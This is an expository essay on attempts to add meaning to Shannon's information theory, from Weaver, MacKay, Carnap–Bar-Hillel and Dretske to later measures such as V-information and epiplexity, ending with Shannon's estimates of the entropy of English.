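None of these theorems depends on what a message means. Shannon wrote near the start of his 1948 paper that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to physical or conceptual things, but that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

Communication equipment must work for every message a customer might choose, so its designer can use only the list of possible messages and their probabilities. Meaning makes no further difference, because a receiver that reproduces the exact words also delivers whatever they mean. If two merchants privately agree to write "wheat" when they mean copper, the meaning of their telegrams changes, but the best code for the line stays the same as long as they send the same words as often as before.

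Shannon's claim is narrow. He did not say that meaning is unimportant or impossible to measure, and his 1945 memorandum had allowed for its influence on the probabilities of messages. The argument is weaker when the receiver only has to produce an approximate copy, because the harm an error does depends on what the message is for. A wrong digit in a price does more harm than a wrong letter in a birthday greeting. Shannon let the designer specify how much each kind of error matters, but his theory does not help the designer decide.

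### Weaver's three levels

Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote the introductory essay in Shannon and Weaver's book. He divided the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can people transmit the symbols?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
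- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the received meaning affect the recipient's conduct in the way the sender wants?

Weaver warned his readers not to confuse information with meaning. If a sender has to choose between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "yes", the choice still amounts to one bit. The measure depends on the range of messages the sender could choose, whichever one he sends. A single digit is enough only because the recipient already has a copy of the Bible, just as telegraph offices shared a list of numbered greetings.

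Weaver still hoped that Shannon's theory would reach levels B and C. He argued that any limit on accuracy at level A also limits the levels above it. He was right, because if "now" and "not" look the same when they come out of the line, the recipient cannot recover the difference from the signal. But such a limit does not help when the line is perfect and the recipient still misunderstands. Weaver saw that this problem is hard to resolve, because if Mr Y asks Mr X whether he understands, and Mr X says "Certainly, I do", Mr X may have misunderstood the question. He illustrated this with a question in Polish and an answer in Japanese.

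He also made the bolder claim that the theory of level A is, to a significant degree, a theory of levels B and C. Shannon's formulas cannot support this on their own, because they give the same values for the merchants' telegrams whether "wheat" means wheat or copper.

### The Macy conferences and Donald MacKay

Shannon was more cautious. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored a series of conferences on feedback and communication in machines, animals and people. At the eighth, in New York in March 1951, Alex Bavelas spoke about communication within groups. As Hayles (1994) recounts in *Boundary Disputes*, Shannon replied that he saw no very close connection between Bavelas's subject and information in the engineers' sense. Bavelas's problem was what to send and to whom, while the engineer's was how best to encode it. Shannon suggested using "subjective probabilities" for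 information in a human mind, but it was unclear how anyone would calculate them. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, for her part, criticized Shannon for using a concept of information that had lost its ordinary connection with meaning, according to Anta (2023) in *Information, meaning and physics*.

Donald MacKay, a researcher at King's College London, spoke at the same conference and offered an alternative. He had started from the limits of scientific measurement and wanted a theory of how observers form a picture of the world, with Shannon's theory as one part of it. MacKay called Shannon's quantity "selective information", because it measures a choice from a fixed set of possibilities. What he called "structural information" enlarges that set. He compared selective information to choosing a folder from a file drawer, and structural information to adding drawers. Hayles gives the example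 of a speaker whose joke falls flat and who then says, "That was a joke." The listener learns from this that messages can be serious or joking, and so how to interpret the previous one.

On this view, the meaning of a message is the change it makes in its receiver. Suppose a signalman reports "track blocked" to the driver of an approaching train and to a records clerk. The words and their probabilities are the same for both, so Shannon's measure is the same, but the meaning differs because the driver brakes and the clerk files the report.

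To measure this difference, MacKay needed a mathematical model of the receiver's possible states and of how each message changes them. An engineer could write such a model for a thermostat, but nobody had one for a human mind. Another person could try to observe the change in the receiver, but a full account would have to include that observer's state of mind, and so on without end. Hayles thinks the difficulty of modelling the receiver explains why few electrical engineers accepted MacKay's theory.

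Some also doubted that information theory was a single theory. MacKay had combined Shannon's measure with two older ones, from the physicist Dennis Gabor's analysis of waveforms and the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. In early 1953 Robert Fano wrote to Colin Cherry, who organised London symposia on the subject, that these were separate fields and impossible to integrate. Fano's list of what people called information theory ended with "miscellaneous speculations", which Anta takes as a criticism of MacKay.

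### The information in a sentence

One way around MacKay's difficulty is to leave out actual receivers. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel asked how much information a sentence carries within a given language, whoever sends or hears it. They imagined an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics and instantly draws every conclusion from what he hears. For this receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, though they accepted that it might tell a real person a good deal. They compared this idealization to the theory of ideal gases, which is useful in physics although no real gas is ideal.

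Their languages name fixed numbers of individuals and properties. A state description specifies which of the properties each individual has, so it describes one complete way the world could be. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. These six yes-or-no facts give 2⁶ = 64 state descriptions. In this theory, the content of a sentence consists of the possibilities it excludes. "Person a is female" excludes 32 of the 64, and a sentence that gives the sex and age of two people excludes 60.

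Measuring the content requires a weight for each possibility. A logical probability, m, gives every state description a positive number, and these numbers add up to one. The m of a sentence is the total for all the states in which it is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures of amount:

cont = 1 − m

inf = −log₂ m

The first is the total weight of the excluded states. The second has the same form as the log(1/p) in Shannon's entropy, but m is how strongly it is rational to expect something before seeing any evidence, while Shannon's probabilities are long-run frequencies.

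Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures, inf and cont, because common intuitions about information conflict. Suppose the receiver learns several unrelated facts about one person, each as likely to be true as false. Intuitively, each fact should add the same amount of information. With inf each adds one bit, but with cont the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. It also seems that two sentences together should never carry more than the sum of their separate amounts. This holds for cont but not for inf. Six yes-or-no properties, for example, give 64 possible combinations. Suppose one sentence states that an individual has one of combinations 1 to 32, and another that the individual has either combination 1 or one of 34 to 64. Each sentence carries one bit, but together they leave only combination 1, so they carry six bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people use "amount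 of information" for at least two different things.

### Two individuals and one property

Both measures depend on m, and logic alone does not determine it. The smallest interesting case has two individuals, a and b, and one property, F. There are four state descriptions:

1. a is F and b is F
2. a is F and b is not
3. b is F and a is not
4. neither is F

The obvious choice is to give each state a weight of 1/4. "Both are F" is true only in state 1, so its cont is 3/4 and its inf is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

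The alternative starts from structure descriptions, which specify how many individuals have the property but not which ones. The three here are "both", "exactly one" and "neither", and each gets a weight of 1/3. States 2 and 3 share the weight for "exactly one", so they get 1/6 each. "Both are F" now has an m of 1/3, so its cont falls to 2/3 and its inf to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| Sentence | m, equal states | inf (bits) | m, equal structures | inf (bits) |
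|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is F | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both are F | 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Exactly one is F | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| At least one is F | 3/4 | 0.42 | 2/3 | 0.58 |

The two choices differ in whether the receiver can learn from experience. If the states have equal weights, the probability that b is F is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 after the receiver learns that a is F. If the structures have equal weights, it rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so learning that b is also F gives only 0.58 bits. The gap widens with more individuals. "All ten are F" carries 10 bits with equal states and 3.46 with equal structures. Once the receiver knows that all ten are F, learning that an eleventh is F gives one bit with equal states and 0.13 with equal structures.

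Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that giving the states equal weights seems very plausible to common sense, but they rejected it for general scientific use because a scientist using those weights could never learn anything about the future from the past. They gave special importance to equal weights for the structures, which allow such learning and which Carnap considered simpler, in a certain sense, than the other options. These are reasons to prefer that choice of m, but many other choices also allow learning.

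Giving the structures equal weight also makes a sentence's information depend on what else the language can express. In a language with the single property "male", "a and b are male" carries 1.58 bits. In the census language, which can also describe people as young or old, the same sentence carries 1.74 bits, although it doesn't mention age.

An engineer can correct a wrong assumption about letter frequencies by counting letters, but nobody can correct m this way, because it describes what to expect before any counting begins.

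### Why a contradiction carries the most information

Suppose the receiver of the census results hears a series of messages, each excluding a different one of the 64 equally weighted states. Each message adds 1/64 to cont, but the amount it adds to inf depends on how many states are left. The first message adds only 0.02 bits, while the 63rd reduces two possibilities to one and adds a full bit. The receiver then knows everything that the language can express. A 64th message that excludes the last state contradicts the others. No state is left, so m is 0, cont reaches its maximum of 1, and inf is infinite.

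The same holds for any contradiction, such as "a is F and a is not F". Carnap and Bar-Hillel had required at the outset that if one sentence logically implies another, the first sentence's information must include the second's. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so its information must include all the information there is. This result does not depend on the choice of m, or even on the two formulas.

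Carnap and Bar-Hillel admitted that it might seem strange for a contradiction to carry the most information, since an ideal receiver would never accept one. They replied that semantic information, as they defined it, does not imply truth. It measures how much a sentence asserts, and a contradiction asserts so much that it is "too informative to be true."

The reply is consistent, but it moves the theory away from what most people want from information. Suppose a is F and b is not. If the four possible states are equally probable, the false sentence "both are F" carries two bits and the true sentence "a is F" carries only one, yet the true sentence is more useful to a reader who wants to find out about a and b. Some later theories, from 1981 on, therefore required information to be true. Shannon's entropy avoids the problem because an impossible message adds nothing to the average.

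### What the theory achieved

Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave exact definitions for a subject that had very few, and they proved that many results of communication theory have counterparts for sentences. For instance, they calculated how much information an intelligence test provides. Suppose that on the available evidence Jones is bright with a probability of 1/4, average with 1/2 and dull with 1/4. Learning directly which he is would yield 1.5 bits on average. The test result can be high, middle or low. Bright people get a high or middle result equally often, dull people get a low or middle result equally often, and average people get a middle result half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A middle result therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high or low result reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 bits to 1, and this happens half the time, so the test yields 0.25 bits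 on average. Carnap and Bar-Hillel called it a pretty poor test. The quantity they calculated is Shannon's mutual information, with logical probabilities in place of frequencies.

They also measured how efficient a vocabulary is. A New Yorker might call the weather warm above 75 degrees Fahrenheit, cold below 40 and temperate in between. In San Francisco he would report "temperate" nearly every time, which conveys very little information, so he would do better to call it warm above 60 degrees and cold below 50.

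The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* still calls the 1952 report the most natural starting point for an overview of the subject. Outside philosophy, the report was hard to use. Its languages could describe only properties of single individuals, so they could not express that one thing is heavier than another, or state a length or a mass. Carnap and Bar-Hillel conceded that this limited the value of their results for the languages of science. They hoped the theory would help people who design experiments and tests, but a psychologist who has given a test to a thousand people can estimate the probabilities from the results and use Shannon's formula directly.

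Engineers had even less reason to adopt Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory. Shannon's coding theorems show that an engineer who ignores entropy will either waste capacity or lose messages. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved no such theorem for cont or inf, so nobody did worse at any task by using a different m or a different formula. They justified their measures by listing requirements and showing that the formulas met them, much as Shannon did with his three conditions.

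### The word "information" and the bandwagon

Shannon called his work a theory of communication. According to Anta, Americans began to call it "information theory" after the first London symposium in 1950, where British researchers already used that name for the study of how scientists gain knowledge. Carnap and Bar-Hillel complained in 1952 that communication theorists called the quantity −Σ p log p "entropy", "uncertainty", "choice" and, confusingly, just "information", without any real effort to clarify the terms. Bar-Hillel's *An examination of information theory* (1955) opens with a man who wants to send the words "I love you" to someone 3,000 miles away. The engineer's job is to reproduce the words quickly and cheaply, so that a recipient who knows the language can understand them. The engineer's calculation leaves out the sender's feelings and the recipient's reaction, but a reader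 who sees the word "information" may easily suppose that it includes them.

The physicist Jerome Rothstein, for example, described scientific measurement in 1951 as a form of communication, with the object as the source, the instrument as the transmitter and the observer as the destination. Anta objects that if a thermometer usually gives 189 kelvin for a gram of helium, a reading of 928 would count as far more information about the gas simply because it is rare. Mutual information between the true temperature and the reading would be a better measure, since it accounts for the thermometer's errors. But calculating it requires probabilities for the temperatures and the errors, which Rothstein's analogy does not supply.

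Such borrowing was common. Pierce later judged most papers published on information theory through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the Institute of Radio Engineers' group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or concentrate on communication by radio and wire.

Shannon answered in 1956 with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that scientists in many fields, attracted by the fanfare, were applying the theory to their own problems, and that its reputation had perhaps outgrown its accomplishments. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his verdict that the subject "has certainly been sold, if not oversold". Shannon warned that the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He expected many of its concepts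 to prove useful in other fields, but only after researchers had framed hypotheses and tested them by experiment, rather than just carrying the words over into a new subject.

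## Dretske and later attempts to define information with meaning

In 1981, twenty-five years after Shannon's editorial, the American philosopher Fred Dretske deliberately borrowed from communication theory in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He tried to explain knowledge and belief as products of something purely physical. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods even if no one sees the tracks, and he thought minds developed out of this kind of information.

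Shannon's quantities are averages, so they could not define what a particular message conveys without being adapted. Dretske (1983) points out in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that one can average how much information two messages carry but not what they convey. For example, there is no average of the news that your grandmother has had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. Dretske therefore kept the probabilities that connect a signal with its source but applied them to one signal at a time.

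### Why the probability must be one

Dretske's definition concerns a signal r, an object s at the source, a property F that the object may have, and k, which is whatever the receiver already knows about the source:

r carries the information that s is F if P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if there is certain to be some, given the gauge's reading. What the receiver already knows also matters. Suppose a message rules out John being at the gym or the office. A receiver who knows that John must be at the gym, the office or the bar gets the information that he is at the bar, but a receiver who doesn't know this does not.

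The connection also has to be lawful. If two rooms are both at 72 degrees, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading would be the same whatever the temperature next door. Dretske thought this requirement gave information a feature that thought also has. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, just as a person can believe the first without believing the second.

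Dretske's main reason for demanding certainty was that information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, which he called the xerox principle. The principle fails if the required probability is anything less than 1. Suppose a railway track is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and a chain of clerks passes on a one-word report. Each clerk relays it correctly nine times in ten and otherwise reports the opposite. The first report is correct with probability 0.9. The second is correct if both clerks are right or both are wrong, so its probability is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

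| Clerks in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the track is blocked if the last report reads "blocked" | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the first report carries the information that the track is blocked, and the second carries the information that the first read "blocked". But the second report does not carry the information that the track is blocked. The same failure occurs at any threshold between a half and one if both clerks only just meet it. If the probability is one at every step, a chain of any length still carries the information.

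Dretske gave two further reasons for requiring a probability of one. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that the track is blocked and the information that the bridge is down, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that both are true, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. Second, with a threshold below one, a person could have the information that something is true without knowing it. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

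In Shannon's terms, Dretske required zero equivocation about whether s is F. On the line that reverses one digit in a hundred, Shannon's measure gives 0.919 bits per digit, but in Dretske's sense no received digit carries the information that the operator sent a 0. Even a code that fails less than once in a hundred million blocks would not meet his condition. It is closer to the condition Shannon used to define zero-error capacity, which is zero for that line.

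### Knowledge as belief caused by information

Dretske defined knowledge, or at least perceptual knowledge, as belief that information causes or sustains. Suppose a friend has agreed to signal his arrival by knocking three times, pausing, and knocking three times more. If that pattern makes you believe he has arrived, you know he has. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, even though he is there, because the pattern carried the information but did not cause your belief.

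On this account, knowledge doesn't require justification, so a dog can know things without having reasons for them. The account also explains why someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery does not know that he will lose, however good his reasons for expecting to. He still has a small chance of winning, so he lacks the information that he will lose.

### Can any real signal meet the condition?

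The obvious objection is that people know almost nothing by this definition, because gauges stick and eyes make mistakes. Dretske replied that engineers face the same problem and solve it by assuming that some conditions stay fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or break, but an engineer who calls the meter a noiseless channel assumes that the spring will work. Dretske called such assumptions "channel conditions" and gave their failure a probability of zero. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air.

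The reply works better for broken springs than for everyday errors. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points to children who ring a doorbell and run away. Such pranks are common enough that nobody can treat their absence as a fixed condition, so a ringing bell leaves the probability of a visitor below one. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), objected that scientists have accepted since the eighteenth century that some errors cannot be eliminated. On his view, we should expect information to fade along a chain.

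Scarantino therefore proposes that a signal carries information about a state whenever it changes that state's probability. He measures the amount with a formula of Fano's:

log₂ [P(state given signal) / P(state)]

A report of "blocked" then carries 0.85 bits about a blocked track after one clerk, 0.71 after two and 0.15 after ten. The average of this quantity over all signals and states is Shannon's mutual information. Dretske had suggested a different measure for single signals, which subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the signal from log₂(1/p), where p is the state's original probability. Scarantino found a flaw in this measure. For the first clerk's report of "blocked", it gives 0.53 bits about a blocked track and also 0.53 bits about a clear one, although the report makes a clear track much less likely. Fano's formula gives 0.85 and −2.32 bits.

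Scarantino's version applies to real signals, but it allows a doorbell to carry information about a visitor who isn't there. Receiving information therefore no longer guarantees knowledge, and that guarantee was what Dretske most wanted.

A related objection is that which possibilities are relevant depends on who is asking. If you see Jimmy come through the door and he has a twin who might have come instead, you do not know that it is Jimmy. If the twin lives abroad, most people would say you do know, but a detective who suspects that the twin has returned would not. Dretske admitted an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" here and replied that ordinary judgements about knowledge contain it too. That is a fair defence of his account of knowledge, but the objection does more damage to his account of information, because he held that information existed before there was anyone to judge which possibilities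 were relevant.

Dretske's use of k causes a similar problem, because he defines information partly by what someone already knows and then defines knowledge by information. He thought that applying the definition repeatedly would eventually eliminate k, but Scarantino has found no worked-out version of this argument. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring a law of nature and asked only that something explain why the correlation persists, though the correlation still had to be perfect.

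### How a belief can be false

For Dretske, a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. Beliefs can be false, so they cannot simply be states that carry information. Dretske compared them to symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts a lake in the wrong place. Dretske argued that brain states get their meaning through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until some internal state responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If an airplane later triggers the same state, the child falsely believes it is a bird.

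Jerry Fodor attacked this account in 1984. Suppose the teacher never showed the child an airplane during the lessons, but the child would have called it a bird if she had. Then the state may have responded all along to things that are birds or airplanes, in which case the child's later answer that an airplane is a bird is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To count the answer as false, Dretske needs a point where learning stops and use begins, but there is no principled way to choose one, since a parent who corrects the child about the airplane is still teaching.

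Dretske's 1983 summary contains a partial reply. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so one could ask why the child has learned the concept of water instead of oxygen. Dretske answered that the concept depends on which properties cause the child's response, and that testing the child with rust or air would show which ones do. But this test depends on how the child would respond to things outside the lessons, and the child would respond to an airplane as if it were a bird. The reply therefore rules out "oxygen" but not "bird or airplane". Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

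From 1986 Dretske relied more on biological function. Feser (2010) explains that people take a doorbell's ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, even when the doorbell is faulty, because its function is to indicate this. People gave the doorbell its function, so Dretske looked for functions that arise without them. His example was a kind of marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point the bacteria north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can lead them up into the oxygen, where they die. Stich describes how Dretske applied the idea to learning. If an animal's internal state indicates some condition, and the animal learns to act on that state because it indicates the condition, then indicating the condition becomes the state's function.

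Dretske used a state's function as a standard that does not depend on what the state responds to at the moment. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can fail at its function by responding to the wrong thing. But the standard is often ambiguous. The bacterium's magnets work perfectly near the bar magnet if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, but they misrepresent if their function is to indicate water with little oxygen. Natural selection would have favoured the same mechanism in either case, so it does not settle which function the magnets have.

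One response is to look at what the receiver does with a signal. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Running into the trees is the right way to react to a leopard, so the first call means a leopard. This does not settle the bacterium's case, because swimming away from oxygen and following the field are normally the same behaviour. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith judged that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but instructively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, there is still no agreed way to separate the causes that determine what a mental state is about from its other causes.

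### Floridi: information must be true

Luciano Floridi defined semantic information as data that is well formed, meaningful and true. *Epistemology & Information* gives a reason for requiring truth: a computer stores "Paris is the capital of Italy" the same way it stores "Paris is the capital of France", but only the true sentence can give anyone knowledge.

In 2004 Floridi scored how informative a sentence is as 1 − θ², where θ measures the sentence's distance from a complete and true description. A complete true description has a θ of 0, a sentence true in every possible state has a θ of 1, and a contradiction has a θ of −1. In the earlier case of two individuals, suppose a is F and b is not. "a is F" leaves two of the four possible states open, so θ is 1/2 and the score is 0.75. "At least one is F" leaves three open and scores 0.44. A contradiction scores zero, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel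 had assigned it the most information.

Calculating θ requires knowing which state is actual, which is usually what the receiver wants to find out. Squaring θ is also a choice, since the formula 1 − |θ| gives the same values at both ends of the scale and ranks the true sentences in the same order. No coding theorem gives a reason to prefer either formula, because the score is not the limit on any task.

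### Skyrms: signals that acquire meaning

Brian Skyrms studied how signals come to carry information. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced, a sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. At first the signals mean nothing, but each player becomes more likely to repeat a choice that has succeeded. Skyrms and his colleagues proved that, with two equally likely states, a simple form of this learning leads to a perfect code with probability one.

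Skyrms described a signal's content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state, measured with the same logarithm as Fano's formula. If there are four equally likely states and a signal occurs only in states 1 and 2, it raises each of their probabilities from 1/4 to 1/2. Its content is one bit for each of these states and minus infinity for the others. Isaac (2018) also represents content as such a list and argues that it captures everything a signal signifies.

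It is hard to say when such a list is false. Skyrms counted a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one. By that definition, a signal that raises the probabilities of both state 1 and state 2 when the actual state is 1 is partly misleading, even though it is accurate but imprecise. The amount of information also does not determine how well the players do. If states 1 and 2 call for the same act, a code that distinguishes them carries more bits but does not help the players do better.

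### Kolchinsky and Wolpert: information needed to survive

Donald MacKay had wanted to define meaning by its effect on the receiver, but he had no model of the receiver. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, need to know only whether the receiver keeps itself in existence. Their method has three steps:

1. The scientist chooses a system, its environment, a period of time and a measure of viability, which is how well the system persists. They use negative entropy, so a system that stays in a narrow range of states has high viability.
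2. The scientist scrambles some of the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, and calculates the viability at the end.
3. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the final viability.

Moving rocks to different fields makes no difference to how long they last, so rocks have almost no semantic information. But a bird that remembers where it stored its winter food may die if it is moved to a different forest.

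In their worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of mutual information with the food's location. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at one end, at the other end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

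Information can also be harmful, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such cases as misrepresentation. But they compare averages over many possible histories, so a negative value shows that the bacterium's information harms it on average, not that any particular signal is false.

Another difficulty is that the scientist chooses the viability measure, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. They note that low entropy does not show that a system has kept its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. Anything that does not affect survival also counts as meaningless, which would normally include the plot of a novel. Like zero-error capacity, their measure is defined as the answer to a definite question, but it has no coding theorem that connects it to a simpler formula.

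### Semantic communication

Wireless engineers use the term "semantic communication" for systems that send what the receiver needs instead of an exact copy. A car's camera might send "pedestrian on the left" rather than the whole picture. This field has theorems about communicating for a particular task. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) treats messages as logical statements, defines codes and capacity for them, and proves upper limits on what codes can achieve. When codes are judged only by the ordinary probability of error, the capacity is the same as in Shannon's theory.

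Shannon's theory already offered much of the possible saving. The sender can leave out any conclusion the receiver can work out from earlier statements, because it has zero entropy given those statements, like the digits of π in Shannon's example. The rate-distortion theorem covers cases where an approximate message is good enough, but the engineer still has to judge how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to mistake one for a cyclist.

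### Observers with limited computing power

Shannon's measures assume a receiver who can carry out any calculation. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans if unlimited computation would reveal them, although nobody may be able to read it in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a set V of prediction methods. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average of −log p that any method in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. V-information is the reduction that X brings:

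I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

If V contains every possible method, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is more limited, decrypting a message can increase its V-information, whereas no processing can increase mutual information. X may also help predict Y even when Y doesn't help predict X, as with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

If the equipment's internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 and its radio signal is the square of that, an observer who can only fit straight lines gets no V-information about one signal from the other, while an unrestricted observer gets 0.92 bits. An engineer worried about leaks can rely on the smaller figure only if the eavesdropper is also limited to fitting straight lines.

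V-information is linked to the task of compression. Arithmetic coding turns predictions into compressed text, so for long sequences V-entropy is the fewest bits per outcome that a compressor limited to the methods in V can average. Xu and colleagues proved that samples give reliable estimates if V is not too complex, with an error that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. The value for a single case can be negative, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this means the model would have done better to ignore the input.

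Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider programs that predict the data within a time limit, and pick the one that minimises

length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data with it

The first term is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure the observer can extract, and the second is the "time-bounded entropy". Consider a generator that stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million digits that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a limited observer, such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so it looks like noise with almost no structure to learn.

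Their experiments suggest that epiplexity captures something useful. They trained models on chess games written in two orders, and the data had higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than when it came after, though reordering leaves Shannon's entropy unchanged. The models trained with the position first were as good at chess puzzles as those trained with the moves first, and clearly better at judging who was ahead. Of the data types they compared, text had the most epiplexity, while more than 99 per cent of the information in a set of small images was random.

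The sum of the two terms is the length of the shortest description of this kind within the time limit, so it corresponds to a definite task. Epiplexity alone has no such theorem. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a new task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the methods for estimating epiplexity do not provide a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train a model directly. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity leaves out the resources used in the learning process.

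### From meaning to receivers

Philosophers disagree about how badly the project of Dretske, Fodor and their successors failed. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University called it a failure because nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress. Judged by Dretske's own aim, the three philosophers have the better case, because he wanted physical facts alone to determine what a belief is about, even when it is false, and no theory is generally agreed to do this.

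The later measures are mostly narrower in scope, covering how much a signal is worth to a particular receiver. Someone must first specify the receiver's payoffs, conditions for survival or computing power, and can then usually calculate the signal's worth with Shannon's formulas or close variants of them. With these measures, an engineer can calculate separately how much the signalman's report of "track blocked" helps the driver avoid a collision and how much it helps the clerk keep accurate records, but the mathematics does not determine which of these to measure.

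## From the entropy of printed English to language models

Shannon's theory left out what texts mean, but he spent years trying to measure how predictable they are. Nobody can calculate the entropy of English directly, because nobody knows the probabilities of English text. Shannon's methods of estimating this entropy are forerunners of today's language models, programs that assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text.

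### Imitation English

Shannon had already treated language as a random process in his memorandum on ciphers. In 1948 he published six samples of what such processes produce, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. These fragments come from three of them:

| Statistics taken from English | Fragment |
|---|---|
| None: all 27 symbols are equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| Frequencies of three-letter groups | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
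| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon used a table of random numbers for the simplest samples and an ordinary book for the others. To imitate letter pairs, he opened the book at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and wrote down the one after it. He looked for this new letter on a third page, and so on. In the resulting text, letter pairs appear about as often as they do in the book. The same method works for words, but Shannon stopped at word pairs because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of work.

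*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes this as an attempt at next-token prediction, the task of today's language models, where a token is a word or part of one. The procedure is similar, but Shannon only wanted to show that a sufficiently complex random process can represent a real source.

He put the redundancy of English at roughly 50 per cent, ignoring any structure that extends over more than about eight letters. Three methods gave similar results:

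- He calculated the entropy of the approximations. Extrapolating to eight letters gives about 2.3 bits per letter, half of the 4.7 bits that 26 equally likely letters would have.
- He considered deleting letters from a text and asking someone to restore them. If people succeed with half the letters missing, the redundancy must be more than 50 per cent.
- He used results from cryptography, such as the running-key argument of 1945.

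Shannon also connected redundancy with crossword puzzles. A square grid with n rows and no black squares has 26^(n²) possible fillings. If R is the redundancy, a random line of n letters reads as English with a probability of about 26^(−Rn), and there are 2n lines, counting rows and columns. The expected number of valid puzzles is therefore about

26^(n² − 2Rn²)

Large crossword puzzles are possible only if a language's redundancy is at most one half. English is close to that limit, so large ones are hard to construct. Three-dimensional puzzles would need a redundancy of at most one third.

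### The guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how much knowing the preceding letters reduces uncertainty about the next one. With letter frequencies alone, the uncertainty is 4.14 bits. It falls to 3.56 bits if the reader knows the previous letter and to about 3.3 if the reader knows the previous two. Shannon had no tables for longer groups, so he turned to word frequencies. He assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n, and calculated 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 per letter. The correct figures under his assumption are about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 per letter, with the probabilities adding up to one at about the 12,370th word rather than the 8,727th. The mistake does not affect his main result, which came from an experiment.

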